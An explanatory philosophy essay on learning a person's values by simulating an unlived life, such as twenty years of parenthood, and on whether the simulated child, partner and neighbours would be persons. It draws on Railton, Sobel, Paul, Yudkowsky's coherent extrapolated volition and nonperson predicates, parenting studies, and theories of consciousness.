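# Simulating the other people that relational experiences require

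## What does it mean to learn a person's values by simulating a life they have not lived?

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what someone would value if they had more knowledge, reflection or experience. Philosophers took up the idea because people often want things that turn out badly for them, and a theory of what is good for a person has to allow for that without ignoring what the person wants. Some artificial intelligence researchers later took it up because a very capable machine could do a great deal of harm by doing exactly what people asked. Perhaps it should instead act on what they would ask for if they understood the matter better.

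If a person lacks a fact, we can fairly easily imagine adding it and seeing what changes. Missing experience is harder to deal with, because experience takes time and tends to change the person who has it. One proposal is to build a detailed computer model of the person, simulate the experience, and examine the model's values at the end. This is especially difficult for relational experiences such as parenthood, marriage or membership of a community, which consist partly in a continuing relationship with other people.

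Mara, an invented example, is thirty and has no children. Someone models her mind as it is now and simulates her having a child and raising it for twenty years, to find out what she would value at fifty: how she would rank her work against her child, which risks she would no longer take, and what she would think of the life she leads now. The answer might bear on whether she would be happy or ought to have a child, but the simulation isn't meant to settle those questions. Mara is the focal person, the one whose values the simulation is meant to reveal, and one complete pass through the twenty years is a run.

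### Advice from someone who knows more

Ideal advisor theories give the best-developed answer to why the woman of fifty should have any authority over the woman of thirty. They hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Richard Brandt gave the idea an influential modern form in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he asked which of a person's desires would survive full and vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

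Later critics mostly argue with Peter Railton's version. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances. The result is A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk will make it worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this, and he knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, but he would still want to want them if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton holds that the facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wish is only a sign of this.

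Asking A+ what he wants for himself would be a mistake, because his needs differ from A's. A may badly need more information, for instance, while A+ already has all of it. Likewise, the Mara who comes out of the run at fifty wants things for her child, but the Mara of thirty has no child, so the older woman's wishes as a mother are not yet advice for the younger one.

Railton noticed that giving people what they need to judge well may disturb their psychology, and so change the interests one set out to measure. He thought this called for caution and some theory of the disturbance, but did not see it as a reason to give up. The difficulty is much greater in a case like hers. Telling Lonnie about dehydration disturbs him very little, whereas bringing up a child for twenty years is about as large a disturbance as an ordinary life contains.

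Some philosophers doubt that there is any good reason to consult the better-informed self. David Enoch compared it to changing the battery in a watch, which makes sense only because the time does not depend on the watch. If a person's desires are what make things good for her, why not go by the desires she already has? Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that the extra information gives her an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet love it once she tries it. Mara's run can serve as evidence whether the wants of a better-acquainted Mara make things good for her or only indicate what is good for her.

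### Can one advisor live several lives?

A life lasts much longer than a taste of pineapple. Fifteen years before that reply, David Sobel had himself argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full information approach is unworkable for whole lives. Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995).

Both think that a description of a life, however complete, leaves something out. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of the later debate, Villiger (2024) quotes Sobel on "revelatory experiences", after which people find importance in facts they already knew but had been "dead to". A childless person, for example, may know that parents worry without grasping what the worry amounts to. So a fully informed advisor would need to have lived the lives she compares, and it is not obvious how one advisor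 can live more than one.

She might live them in sequence and remember each. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, explains what goes wrong with this by way of 1963. If every one of the lives includes the news of Kennedy's assassination, the news has its real effect on the advisor only the first time. A Mara who had already spent twenty years childless, and remembered them, would likewise not be the woman who has her first baby in her early thirties. Sobel therefore considers an amnesia model. Applied to Mara, it goes like this:

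1. The advisor starts from Mara's situation at thirty and lives one of the lives open to her, say the one with a child, with no idea that she is anyone other than Mara.
2. She forgets all of it, goes back to thirty and lives another life, without the child.
3. She does the same for every other life in the comparison.
4. All the memories return together, and she decides which life she would want for the Mara of thirty.

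Sobel doubts that the last step can work. By then the advisor has an outlook of her own, which need not be the mother's or the childless woman's. Remembering how it felt to put a child first is different from doing so, and she may weigh the memory wrongly. She might also go mad, or think so little of an ordinary life after all she has known that she judges the original Mara better off dead. Consulting her at several stages instead of at the end does not obviously help, since her judgments may differ from one stage to the next. Rosati has the deeper worry that there may be no single point of view that takes in everything full information would have to include, because what people can appreciate depends on their character and outlook, which vary from life to life.

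Campbell thinks an advisor with amnesia could still rank lives if she judged only how satisfying each one felt from the inside. She compares the lives two at a time, gives two points to the more satisfying one or one point to each if they are too close to call, and ranks them by their totals. But Campbell grants that the advisor might not want the most satisfying life for her actual self. Mara's run is about what Mara would value, so his method does not apply to it, at least not directly.

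Sobel's argument depends on the advisor never making a mistake, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the argument. A definition of someone's good may have to meet that standard, but Mara's simulation is a method of finding out about that good, and it doesn't have to be infallible any more than a medical test does. The simulation also attempts less than Sobel's advisor, because each run covers one life and nobody inside it has to compare lives. Someone outside the run would still have to make that comparison and decide how far the mother's values represent those of the woman who has no child.

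### What parenthood teaches and what it changes

Sobel and Rosati were testing a theory of well-being, whereas L. A. Paul starts from a person who has to make a decision. Her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), whose central example is parenthood, drew wide attention to a difficulty that Villiger traces back to Sobel and Rosati, among others.

Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches people what it is like, which they could not have learned any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what they are like, for instance by replacing their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative. Having a child is both for most people, and Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are both.

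Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that a childless person cannot know what having her own child will be like, or how she will respond to it. Paul compares her to the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until the scientist walks out and sees red, she does not know what seeing red is like, so she cannot know whether it will delight or frighten her, or how much. Similarly, Paul argues, nothing in the childless person's past is close enough to the sight and touch of her newborn, or to the exhaustion and hormonal changes, for her to project from it. Babysitting and hearing other parents' stories are not enough.

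This means she can't decide in the usual way, which is to estimate how good each outcome would be, weight it by its probability and pick the option with the best total. She has no estimate for the outcome that matters most. Cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, need those estimates too.

Paul focuses on birth and the first encounter with the baby, but much of the change in Mara over twenty years would probably be slower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love changes people in steps too small to notice: no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone, but decades later the two people have a bond neither could have imagined at the start. Raising a child surely involves both sudden and gradual change, which is a reason to run the simulation for twenty years rather than a week.

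Simulation looks attractive here because Mara cannot imagine the experience well enough, and other parents can tell her only how it went for them. Even good statistics about other people are not enough to establish her own chances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss argues that if half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, a woman still cannot claim a 50% chance for herself unless she can rule out belonging to some group with different odds. A simulation of Mara would provide evidence about Mara herself. Crockett (2026) also observes in *Transformative Experience* that experimenters have trouble producing transformative experiences on demand. A simulation would do so, while the real Mara would still be thirty and would not yet have chosen.

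She would still not know what having the child is like. Paul remarks in a footnote that even a perfect duplicate of yourself, who had the child and then told you about it, probably could not get that across. The duplicate could still tell her what it had come to care about, which may be enough for value extrapolation. It would not be enough for Paul. As Villiger explains, Paul thinks a choice is authentic only if the chooser can imagine the outcome from the inside, and a value the chooser is merely told about does not count.

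Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how much of a transformative experience is hidden from people who haven't had it. Elizabeth Harman argues that bringing up a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind argues that someone with a good enough imagination can extrapolate from babysitting. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This finding is a problem for Paul, but the simulation is meant to predict what a person will care about, which is a different task from predicting how they will feel. If the critics are right, simulating Mara's life might be needlessly elaborate, because she could mostly work out what she would care about without it, but if Paul is right, it may be the only way to find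 out in advance.

An experience can change a person's priorities without improving them. Heroin, for example, teaches people what it is like and rearranges their priorities, but nobody treats the new priorities as a good guide to how to live. Similarly, a simulation run could show that Mara would come to put her child before everything else without showing that she is making a mistake at thirty.

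### Extrapolating everybody

The most ambitious use of these ideas is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates the agreement condition by noting that nearly everyone might object to becoming paperclips and still disagree about pizza toppings.

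Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would not help him. The step from what Fred says to what he wants is so short here that nobody notices taking it. For longer steps, Yudkowsky leaves the procedure open. The AI starts from what it knows about Fred, which might be a complete readout of his brain or only an approximate model of his mind, and then does "something complicated". One possible procedure is to let a simulated Fred live through more of life, though Yudkowsky does not commit to it.

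He does name some ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable, and two of them apply to Mara. Spread is his word for unpredictability. If she would end up with different values after raising a placid, healthy child than after raising one who was often ill, an observer would learn little from a single run, and someone would have to simulate the twenty years many times with a different child each time. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Mara as she is now. If Paul is right, part of what Mara learns cannot be explained at all, so the distance could be considerable even if there is nothing strange about the woman she becomes.

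Yudkowsky wants spread and distance to weaken positive instructions much faster than warnings. By that rule, discovering that Mara would come to love a child more than anything might be a reason to warn her before she unknowingly rules out having one, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to arrange a child for her.

Nobody has simulated a whole human life in this way. Yudkowsky himself thought social interaction was "probably intractable for real-world prediction", and that individual wants were no easier to predict. Mara's case is therefore a question of principle. Even with a perfectly accurate model of Mara, a simulation of twenty years of parenthood needs a child who cries at night, learns to talk, lies about homework and eventually moves out. The child and everyone else Mara meets there are secondary figures, and whoever builds the simulation has to put something in those roles. Is the simulated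 child someone? If not, and it only behaves like a child as far as Mara can see, will she come to value what she would have valued after raising a real one?

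## Why can the child, partner or neighbours not be left out?

Neither question would arise if the simulation contained only Mara. Without simulating an infant, someone could give her mind more information and far more time to think, then ask for her view on raising children. One of the first precise proposals for value extrapolation started from roughly this idea, although Yudkowsky had rejected it eight years earlier.

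### Growing up together or thinking alone

Yudkowsky put "had grown up farther together" into his formula because he did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision "alone in a padded cell". He argues that people predictably deal with other people, so an extrapolation that ignores this is less accurate. He also thinks social influence is part of what makes people nicer, so an extrapolation without it might end with a worse person.

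These reasons don't always favour the same simulation. Some people live with partners who belittle them, so an accurate forecast of Mara's life has to give that possibility some weight, though nobody would expect living with such a partner to improve her. Yudkowsky lets the extrapolation ignore social influences that people would judge not worth including, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television. Somebody, or some procedure, therefore picks the kind of partner and neighbours Mara gets, and so influences what she comes to value.

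The padded-cell argument shows that an extrapolation has to take account of other people's effects on Mara, but not that it has to contain those people. An insurer, for example, takes account of other drivers without modelling any of them individually. Whether an extrapolation could treat a child the same way depends on how children change their parents.

The alternative comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) borrows Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a goal indirectly, by describing a process that would work the goal out. His companion post, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), proposes putting an emulation of one human being in a hypothetical environment with access to an immensely powerful computer, then adopting whatever values the emulation eventually decides on. Christiano did not think this was an adequate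 way to control an AI, but as far as he knew it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible.

In the discussion under *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, one reader objected that isolation would ruin the deliberator. If someone kidnapped you, locked you in a box and told you to spend the rest of your life deciding whether to cure Brad of cancer, you might be mentally ill after ten years, and you might give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulated copy of you would feel the same way.

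Christiano replied that the computer changes the situation. Among the first things the deliberator would probably do with it are making the surroundings extremely pleasant and creating a community to work with, made up of copies of the deliberator, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The deliberator therefore wouldn't be alone for long, and the other people would be added with less planning than if the designer had put them there. Other readers doubted that one person could organise a society of emulations while keeping their own values from drifting, or that any decent person would simulate an Earth, given how much suffering it would contain.

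Much of what Christiano wants the deliberator to do is philosophy, and a person may be able to do a good deal of it alone. But if Paul is right, Mara cannot learn what motherhood would do to her values just by thinking, even with an unlimited computer. She would have to simulate herself with a child, as in the original proposal.

### What another person contributes

A baby wakes at three in the morning whether or not Mara has a deadline. Over the months they adapt to each other, as she finds out what calms the baby and it learns to expect her. Later the child refuses to play the piano, makes friends Mara dislikes and, at fifteen, calls Mara's job pointless. Mara will resist some of this, and some of it will change her mind. If she imagined these scenes on her own, she would have to make up her daughter's side as well, and the daughter would want only what Mara chose for her to want.

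Sally Xie, a psychologist who works with Paul on studies of new parents, thinks relationships are central to transformative experience for much the same reason. She told Templeton Ideas, the John Templeton Foundation's magazine, that parents don't know what to expect "because there's another person on the other end".

Rachel Magid and Laura Schulz describe one way that other person's wishes become the parent's values. In *Moral Alchemy* (2017), they argue that caring about people involves caring about what they care about, so things with no moral importance of their own can acquire some. If Mara's daughter cannot sleep without her stuffed rabbit, leaving it on a train becomes a small wrong. When a loved one cared more about a behaviour than they did themselves, people in one experiment expected outsiders to condemn it more readily, and people in another judged it more morally important. These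 judgements were about particular behaviours, so they are weak evidence of how far someone's values change over twenty years. Still, the mechanism needs someone whose preferences Mara does not already share and cannot control.

It also matters that Mara would love this child and not just children. Suppose her daughter is funny and stubborn. If Mara loved her for those qualities, she should be willing to swap her for a slightly funnier girl. Parents don't think like this, and philosophers disagree about why. Niko Kolodny, in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), holds that to love someone is partly to value one's relationship with them. On this view, Mara's reason for loving the girl is that the girl is her daughter, and no other child, however similar, stands in that relation to her.

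David Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), finds the reason in the girl herself. He thinks love is an awareness of her value as a person, and that this awareness disarms our emotional defences against her. Everyone has this value, but it doesn't allow for comparison or exchange, so we have no reason to accept another child as a substitute just because that child has it too.

Kolodny's view makes a shared history essential to love, and Velleman's requires that the loved one really be a person. If Mara spends the twenty years alone, then on both views she has nobody to love, and she would reach fifty without the value most parents would probably put first.

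Partners shape each other as well. Psychologists call one form of this the Michelangelo phenomenon, after the sculptor's supposed belief that he was releasing a figure already hidden in the stone. *Close Partner as Sculptor of the Ideal Self* (Stephen Drigotas, Caryl Rusbult and colleagues, 1999) reported four studies of couples. People who felt their partners saw and treated them as the person they wanted to be tended to move closer to being that person. A woman who would like to be braver, for example, may become braver with a partner who assumes that she is. The evidence is largely correlational, and people who are already changing for the better may find their partners more encouraging. But if the effect is even partly real, who Mara lives with will affect how close she gets to being the person she wishes she were, which is another part of Yudkowsky's formula.

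A simulation might leave out the child and give Mara only the exhaustion, the hormones and the rushes of love, in the right order, for twenty years. If Chang (2015) is right, this could miss some of the ways that becoming responsible for a child would change her. *Transformative Choices* suggests that Steve Jobs was arguably changed by being fired from Apple, not by his experience of it. Similarly, military training may change a cadet because it trains her to kill, whatever it feels like to her. Chang adds that an event may affect people differently depending on whether they chose it, so a planned pregnancy and an accidental one might change Mara in different ways.

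Even if the engineer tried to give Mara only the belief that she has a child, the simulation would have to contain a child, or at least everything about a child that Mara could notice. The engineer might propose this because being fired could hardly have changed what Jobs valued if he had never found out about it, so perhaps the belief that he had been fired was what changed him. But Mara's belief would have to survive twenty years of ordinary checking. She will look into the cot and expect to find someone there, and she will ask questions and expect answers that fit with last week's.

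### How much depends on which child it is

It is hard to measure how much other people change someone's values, because people tend to choose friends and partners who already resemble them. Children are a partial exception, because parents can usually decide whether to have a child but not its sex. Researchers have therefore compared parents of daughters with parents of sons. Because everyone in the comparison is a parent, any difference comes from who the child is, not from parenthood in general.

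Washington (2008), in *Female Socialization*, applied this to members of the US Congress. Among members with the same number of children, each daughter made a liberal vote more likely, particularly on reproductive rights. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Daughters Vote* reports the scores out of 100 that the National Organization for Women gave House members. Among members with two children, those with one daughter averaged nine points more than those with two sons, and those with two daughters averaged another 18 points more.

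A study of later Congresses did not reproduce that finding. In *Family Ties?*, Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (2019) studied male legislators between 2007 and 2017 and found that, once they took party into account, having a daughter did not predict support for women's issues or willingness to cosponsor women's bills. They point out that party leaders now leave members little room to vote as they please. Daughters might still change what a legislator values without changing his votes, although the earlier result may have been less reliable than it seemed.

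*Identifying Judicial Empathy* (Glynn and Sen, 2015) covers 224 federal appeals judges, who don't answer to party leaders, and their votes in 990 cases about women's rights, mostly employment discrimination. Judges with at least one daughter voted in a feminist direction about 7 percentage points more often than judges with the same number of children but only sons. Republican judges accounted for most of the difference.

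Glynn and Sen consider several explanations: a judge might learn from his daughter about problems he had never had to think about, want to protect her, give in to her arguments, or have a stake in her career. Having more than one daughter made no further difference, which counts against the idea that judges give in to arguments, since more daughters should mean more arguing. Someone designing a simulation would need to know which explanation is right, because a judge can want to protect a daughter who has never said a word, but he can learn from her about harassment at work only if she has a job and a boss.

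Results for the general public are more mixed. Oswald and Powdthavee (2010), in *Daughters and Left-Wing Voting*, found in surveys that followed the same people over time that daughters moved parents towards left-wing parties and sons towards right-wing ones. American researchers found instead that daughters made parents more Republican. Lee and Conley (2016), in *Does the gender of offspring affect parental political orientation?*, considered possible explanations for the contradiction, including publication bias, and found no effect of children's gender on parents' politics across thirty-six countries.

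Clayton, de Kadt and Dumas (2022), in *Daughters Do Not Affect Political Beliefs in a New Democracy*, counted eleven positive results among fourteen earlier Western studies, but found no effect in their own data on more than 7,500 South Africans. They speculate that a daughter changes her parents' views only where parents can see real opportunities for women. Japan is a difficult case for that explanation. Women there still face large gaps in pay and political power, yet Daina Chiba and Yoshikuni Ono found in *Do Daughters Change Their Fathers?* that Japanese fathers whose first child was a girl held more egalitarian views on gender roles than those whose first child was a boy, and were more willing to let married couples keep separate surnames. Dolan (2026), in *The first-daughter effect*, reports that the two groups of fathers did not differ on immigration, national security or general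 ideology.

The best estimate so far is probably in *Does having daughters affect political preferences?* (Yang, Johannesson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance and used data on 156,236 people in 39 countries. Having daughters increased support for gender equality by 2.6% of a standard deviation and had no detectable effect on left-right views. The effect on support for gender equality is very small. If you picked two otherwise similar parents at random, one with a daughter and one without, the parent with the daughter would be more egalitarian about 50.7% of the time.

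A small average effect could result from larger changes in opposite directions. *Papa Does Preach* (2017) estimates that having daughters reduced support for abortion law by 25% among right-wing legislators in France and increased it by 12% among Democrats in the United States. The proposed explanation is that having a daughter moves a paternalistic father further in the direction he already leaned. If so, the effect on Mara would depend on the values she starts with, and an average would not predict it. This is an argument for simulating her in particular. But several other findings about politicians' and voters' daughters have failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely much on this one.

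None of these studies measures what Mara's run is mainly meant to find out, such as whether she would put her child before her work. A child's sex is also a crude description of who the child is. Health and temperament may well matter more to a parent's life, but their effects are harder to separate from those of the parents' own genes and behaviour. The studies give some evidence that who the child is can matter, at least for closely related attitudes, but they do not support the idea that having a daughter instead of a son transforms parents' politics.

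Other researchers follow people into parenthood to see whether their values change. In *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, Wehner and colleagues compared 248 first-time parents with 294 people in relationships who had no children. They asked about six kinds of goal, including achievement, power and intimacy, and found little average change, but women without children cared more about achievement and variety than mothers did. Because the goals changed so little, this difference suggests that people who have children already differ from those who don't before the first child arrives.

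If this stability lasted for twenty years, Mara's run would reveal much less than Paul's argument suggests. But the study may not have been able to detect the relevant change. According to PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals*, the first survey came six weeks before the due date. By then the parents had already had most of a pregnancy to rearrange their priorities. The last survey came a year after the birth. The questions were also very general, so a mother might rate intimacy exactly as she did before the birth and yet now be willing to give up almost anything for her child.

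Paul and Xie are studying transformation more directly. According to Templeton Ideas, expectant parents tell their life stories three months before the birth and say what they think parenthood will teach them. Three months after the birth, they report how well their expectations matched what happened. This should help show whether new parents feel they have learned something they could not have learned otherwise, though six months is too short to reveal the slower changes that come with bringing up a teenager.

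### Where the cast ends

Simulating a child and a partner is not enough, because Mara's daughter will go to school, where there have to be teachers and other children. If she comes home in tears because her best friend has dropped her, the friend must have had a reason, perhaps trouble at home, so the friend's home life has to be simulated too. People further away matter less, and Bostrom has suggested that a simulation could model some people only well enough for the others to notice nothing wrong. But it is hard to know in advance who will stay in the background, since a bus driver Mara never speaks to would become one of the most important people in her life if he ran over her child.

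Communities raise a further difficulty. Charles Taylor argues in *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990) that some shared goods cannot be broken down into separate benefits to each person, as a flood barrier's protection of a town can be broken down into the protection of each house. A culture is one such good, because it makes certain ways of acting and feeling possible in the first place. Friendship is another, because it depends on an understanding between the friends that they value it, and two people who only privately enjoy each other's company do not yet have that understanding.

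Suppose the families on Mara's street look after each other's children. Mara may come to value their shared understanding that anyone would step in if something went wrong, which one person cannot have alone. But she could believe in this understanding and be mistaken, and the false belief might change her just as much. So Taylor's argument requires real participants only if the run has to contain the community itself, not merely Mara's belief in it.

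Even a modest cast adds up quickly. Give Mara one child, one partner and 30 other people who stay close to her throughout:

(1 + 1 + 30) figures × 20 years = 640 person-years per run

Spread, in Yudkowsky's sense, requires many runs. A thousand runs would contain 32,000 secondary figures, who would live a total of 640,000 years, compared with 20,000 years for all the versions of Mara. Reusing the same partner and friends would make the designer's work easier, but it would not reduce the number of secondary figures, because they would have to live through a different twenty years in each run.

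A thousand runs is a reasonable number. Suppose Mara has a daughter in half of them and a son in the other half, and an investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference in her views at the usual 5% significance level. With 500 runs of each kind, the difference would have to be about 0.18 standard deviations. Yang and colleagues found a difference of 0.026 standard deviations for gender equality, and detecting one that small would take roughly 23,000 runs of each kind and nearly 1.5 million secondary figures. Nobody needs to know Mara's views that precisely. Fewer runs might also be enough to detect such a difference, because the figure from Yang and colleagues describes variation between different people, and runs that all begin with the same woman would probably vary less.

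The 30 close others are only the people close to Mara. If each of the 32 figures had 30 close relationships of their own, with no overlap, every run would need another 960 people. In real life these relationships would overlap a lot, but most of the daughter's classmates and the partner's colleagues would not be on Mara's list. An investigator could simulate less by shortening the run or giving Mara fewer friends. With only the child and the partner, a thousand runs would still involve 2,000 figures and 40,000 person-years.

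## Would the simulated others be persons?

Those 40,000 person-years matter in themselves only if somebody is living them. A person here means a being with the full moral standing of a human being. A moral patient is any being whose interests count for its own sake, which on most views includes dogs. Nick Bostrom calls moral harm done to minds inside a computation "mindcrime". If Mara's simulated daughter is a person, ending the run may kill her, and she suffers if she is often ill during it.

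### How a prediction might turn into a person

Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, an essay from 2008, raised the problem for an AI that nobody has asked to simulate anyone. It only has to predict the people around it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that has to predict people well will look for the most accurate models of them it can find.
2. Sometimes the most accurate model works by resembling the thing it models. Astronomers deduced that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and to do so they had to work out, moment by moment, where a simplified Uranus would be.
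3. People talk about their own experiences. An accurate model of a man therefore has to predict what he would say if someone asked whether he was conscious, and a model that closely resembles him will arrive at "yes" for much the same reason he does.
4. Such a model may well be a person, though not necessarily the same person as the man.

The AI would also try out many models and discard the ones that fit the evidence badly. If the models are people, they die when the AI discards them, and Yudkowsky thinks there could be trillions of them.

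The argument is weakest where it infers that an accurate model of a person must resemble one. Actuaries predict deaths fairly well without modelling anyone's heart, and a more detailed model might still calculate probabilities instead of simulating one particular person. Yudkowsky replies that a part of the model labelled "abstract" still exists in the machine and interacts with the other parts, and that the whole may be sentient anyway. This shows that abstraction doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that accurate models usually are people. He considers it likely, but not certain, that such a model would be a person.

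Mara's case depends less on that step, because the simulation's designer intends the resemblance. The simulated Mara has to change as the real one would, so the designer copies how her mind works. Her daughter has to respond to Mara for twenty years as some child would, even though she isn't a prediction of any actual girl. The most straightforward way to do this is to simulate a child's mind, though something simpler might also work.

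### A test that may err in only one direction

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI could apply to a model before running it. The test has two possible answers, "definitely not a person" and "don't know". It may be wrong in one direction but never in the other:

| | Answer: "definitely not a person" | Answer: "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| **The figure is a person** | Forbidden error | Acceptable |
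| **The figure is not a person** | Correct, and useful | Permitted error |

A cook follows the same rule if he serves a guest with a severe nut allergy only dishes he knows are free of nuts. The guest will eat less well, because the cook will hold back many dishes that were safe, but will avoid a potentially fatal reaction.

An AI could use several such tests, and a figure would need to pass only one. Designers could then build separate tests for different kinds of simulation, such as weather models and simple games. But each additional test adds another chance of a forbidden error. Suppose there are ten tests, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let some person through. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one test has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

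A test that always returns "don't know" will never wrongly clear a person, but it is useless. One that cleared only spreadsheets and thunderstorms would be nearly as useless here. To help with Mara's run, the test would have to clear a figure that can pass for her daughter for years. Such a figure would have a lot in common with a person, so a mistake is most likely in cases like this. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no test that did anything nontrivial, but he thought that finding one should, in theory, take less than a full explanation of consciousness, since it would only require knowing enough to recognise when consciousness is absent.

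One reader objected that personhood is a sliding scale, since he cares less about a dog than about a human, and even less about a fly. Even if personhood has a sharp boundary, a test for nonpersons would protect only persons. A simulated dog in real pain is definitely not a person, so the test could correctly classify it as a nonperson, but running the simulation would still be mindcrime. Yudkowsky says he is looking for a process that is not conscious, not a person and not deserving of a citizen's rights, as if the three always coincided, but several philosophers think they don't.

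### What would make the partner someone?

Mara's partner is an easier case than her child, because he is an adult when the run begins. Suppose for now that the simulation models his brain in as much detail as hers.

Functionalists hold that a mental state such as pain or love is defined by its role in a mind, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A mind could then exist in any material that supports the right organisation. Critics often object that a simulated brain would no more produce consciousness than a simulated storm would make things wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that "simulation" is an outsider's description of the machine, which is also a physical object whose states cause one another. If consciousness depends on causal organisation, and the machine itself has the same causal organisation as a conscious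 brain, then the machine is conscious too. They state this as a theorem and admit that it follows almost immediately from their definitions. The argument therefore depends on whether both conditions are true. If they are, Mara's simulated partner loves her and resents the night feeds just as a man with that brain would.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks simulating a person would probably not produce consciousness. He argues in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that simulating something produces the real thing only if the real thing is itself a computation. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, for example, but a simulated stomach does not digest anything. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether consciousness is a computation, as addition is.

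Seth compares consciousness to digestion because a brain, unlike a computer, has no clean division between software and hardware. Some neurons, for example, appear to fire to clear away the waste products of their own metabolism, so it is hard to separate the signals they send from what they do to stay alive. He suspects that feelings originate in the way a brain keeps its body alive. John Searle used the term "biological naturalism" for this kind of view, which holds that life is necessary for consciousness but may not be enough. On this view, Mara's simulated partner feels no love, just as a simulated storm produces no rain. Giving him a simulated metabolism would not change this, because it would not keep anything alive.

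The best-known argument on the other side is a thought experiment in which a person's brain cells are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems odd to suppose that their experience fades. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* gives two replies. Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion, because if the material matters, replacing the cells does affect the person's experience, and they need not notice. Others doubt that exact replacements are possible. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon cell would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

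The thought experiment already assumes a perfect model of Mara, so this second reply may seem beside the point. Seth answers that imagining such obstacles away teaches us little about the actual world. But he also says that he has no conclusive argument and that biological naturalism is a minority view.

Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to the theory, consciousness belongs to physical systems whose parts affect one another so that the whole is more than the parts taken separately, and a quantity called Φ measures how much more. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an example used by the theory's proponents Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, in which two small systems do exactly the same thing, but one has some Φ and the other has none because its signals only travel forwards. Tononi and Koch think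 a brain and a digital simulation of it differ in the same way. As they put it in *Consciousness* (2014), a simulated giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. The computer is itself a physical system, but they suspect that it would count as many tiny systems with very little Φ each.

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) points out that the theory would count a silicon brain as conscious if its physical causal structure were very similar to that of a natural one, so the view is not strictly biological. Because the theory ties consciousness to the hardware, an engineer could run the same model of Mara's partner on two machines and create a conscious being on only one of them.

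Even if the partner feels nothing, he might be a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from John Rawls's view that two capacities make someone a full and equal member of society. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. They argue that neither requires feelings. Rawls does mention affection for other people, but they think a firm disposition to take others' wellbeing into account could take its place. A partner who does his share of the night feeds, keeps his promises and leaves a career he has come to think pointless seems to have both capacities.

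To support this, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine AI systems that have worked alongside humans and followed the rules scrupulously. When it is time to divide the proceeds, the humans tell them they will get nothing, because they lack feelings and so never really understood the rules. This seems unfair. But the example only partly fits Mara's partner, since he cooperates with Mara and not with the investigators, who benefit from his twenty years but never offered him any terms.

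Someone might also conclude that a standard is flawed if it counts beings with no inner life as persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider this position defensible, and one of them used to hold it. They now tentatively prefer to accept that artificial persons could exist and to rethink what people would owe them.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three conditions that an AI must meet to be a person, though meeting them may not be enough. It must have agency, understand that others have minds and be able to talk to them, and be self-aware. Mara's partner pursues goals, realises that Mara thinks he has forgotten her birthday, and worries about whether he is a good father.

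The partner does less well on one part of self-awareness, knowing what sort of system one is and where one is in the world. He believes he is made of flesh and lives in a flat. But people who have never heard of neurons are still people, and it would be strange if the investigators could stop him from being a person just by deceiving him.

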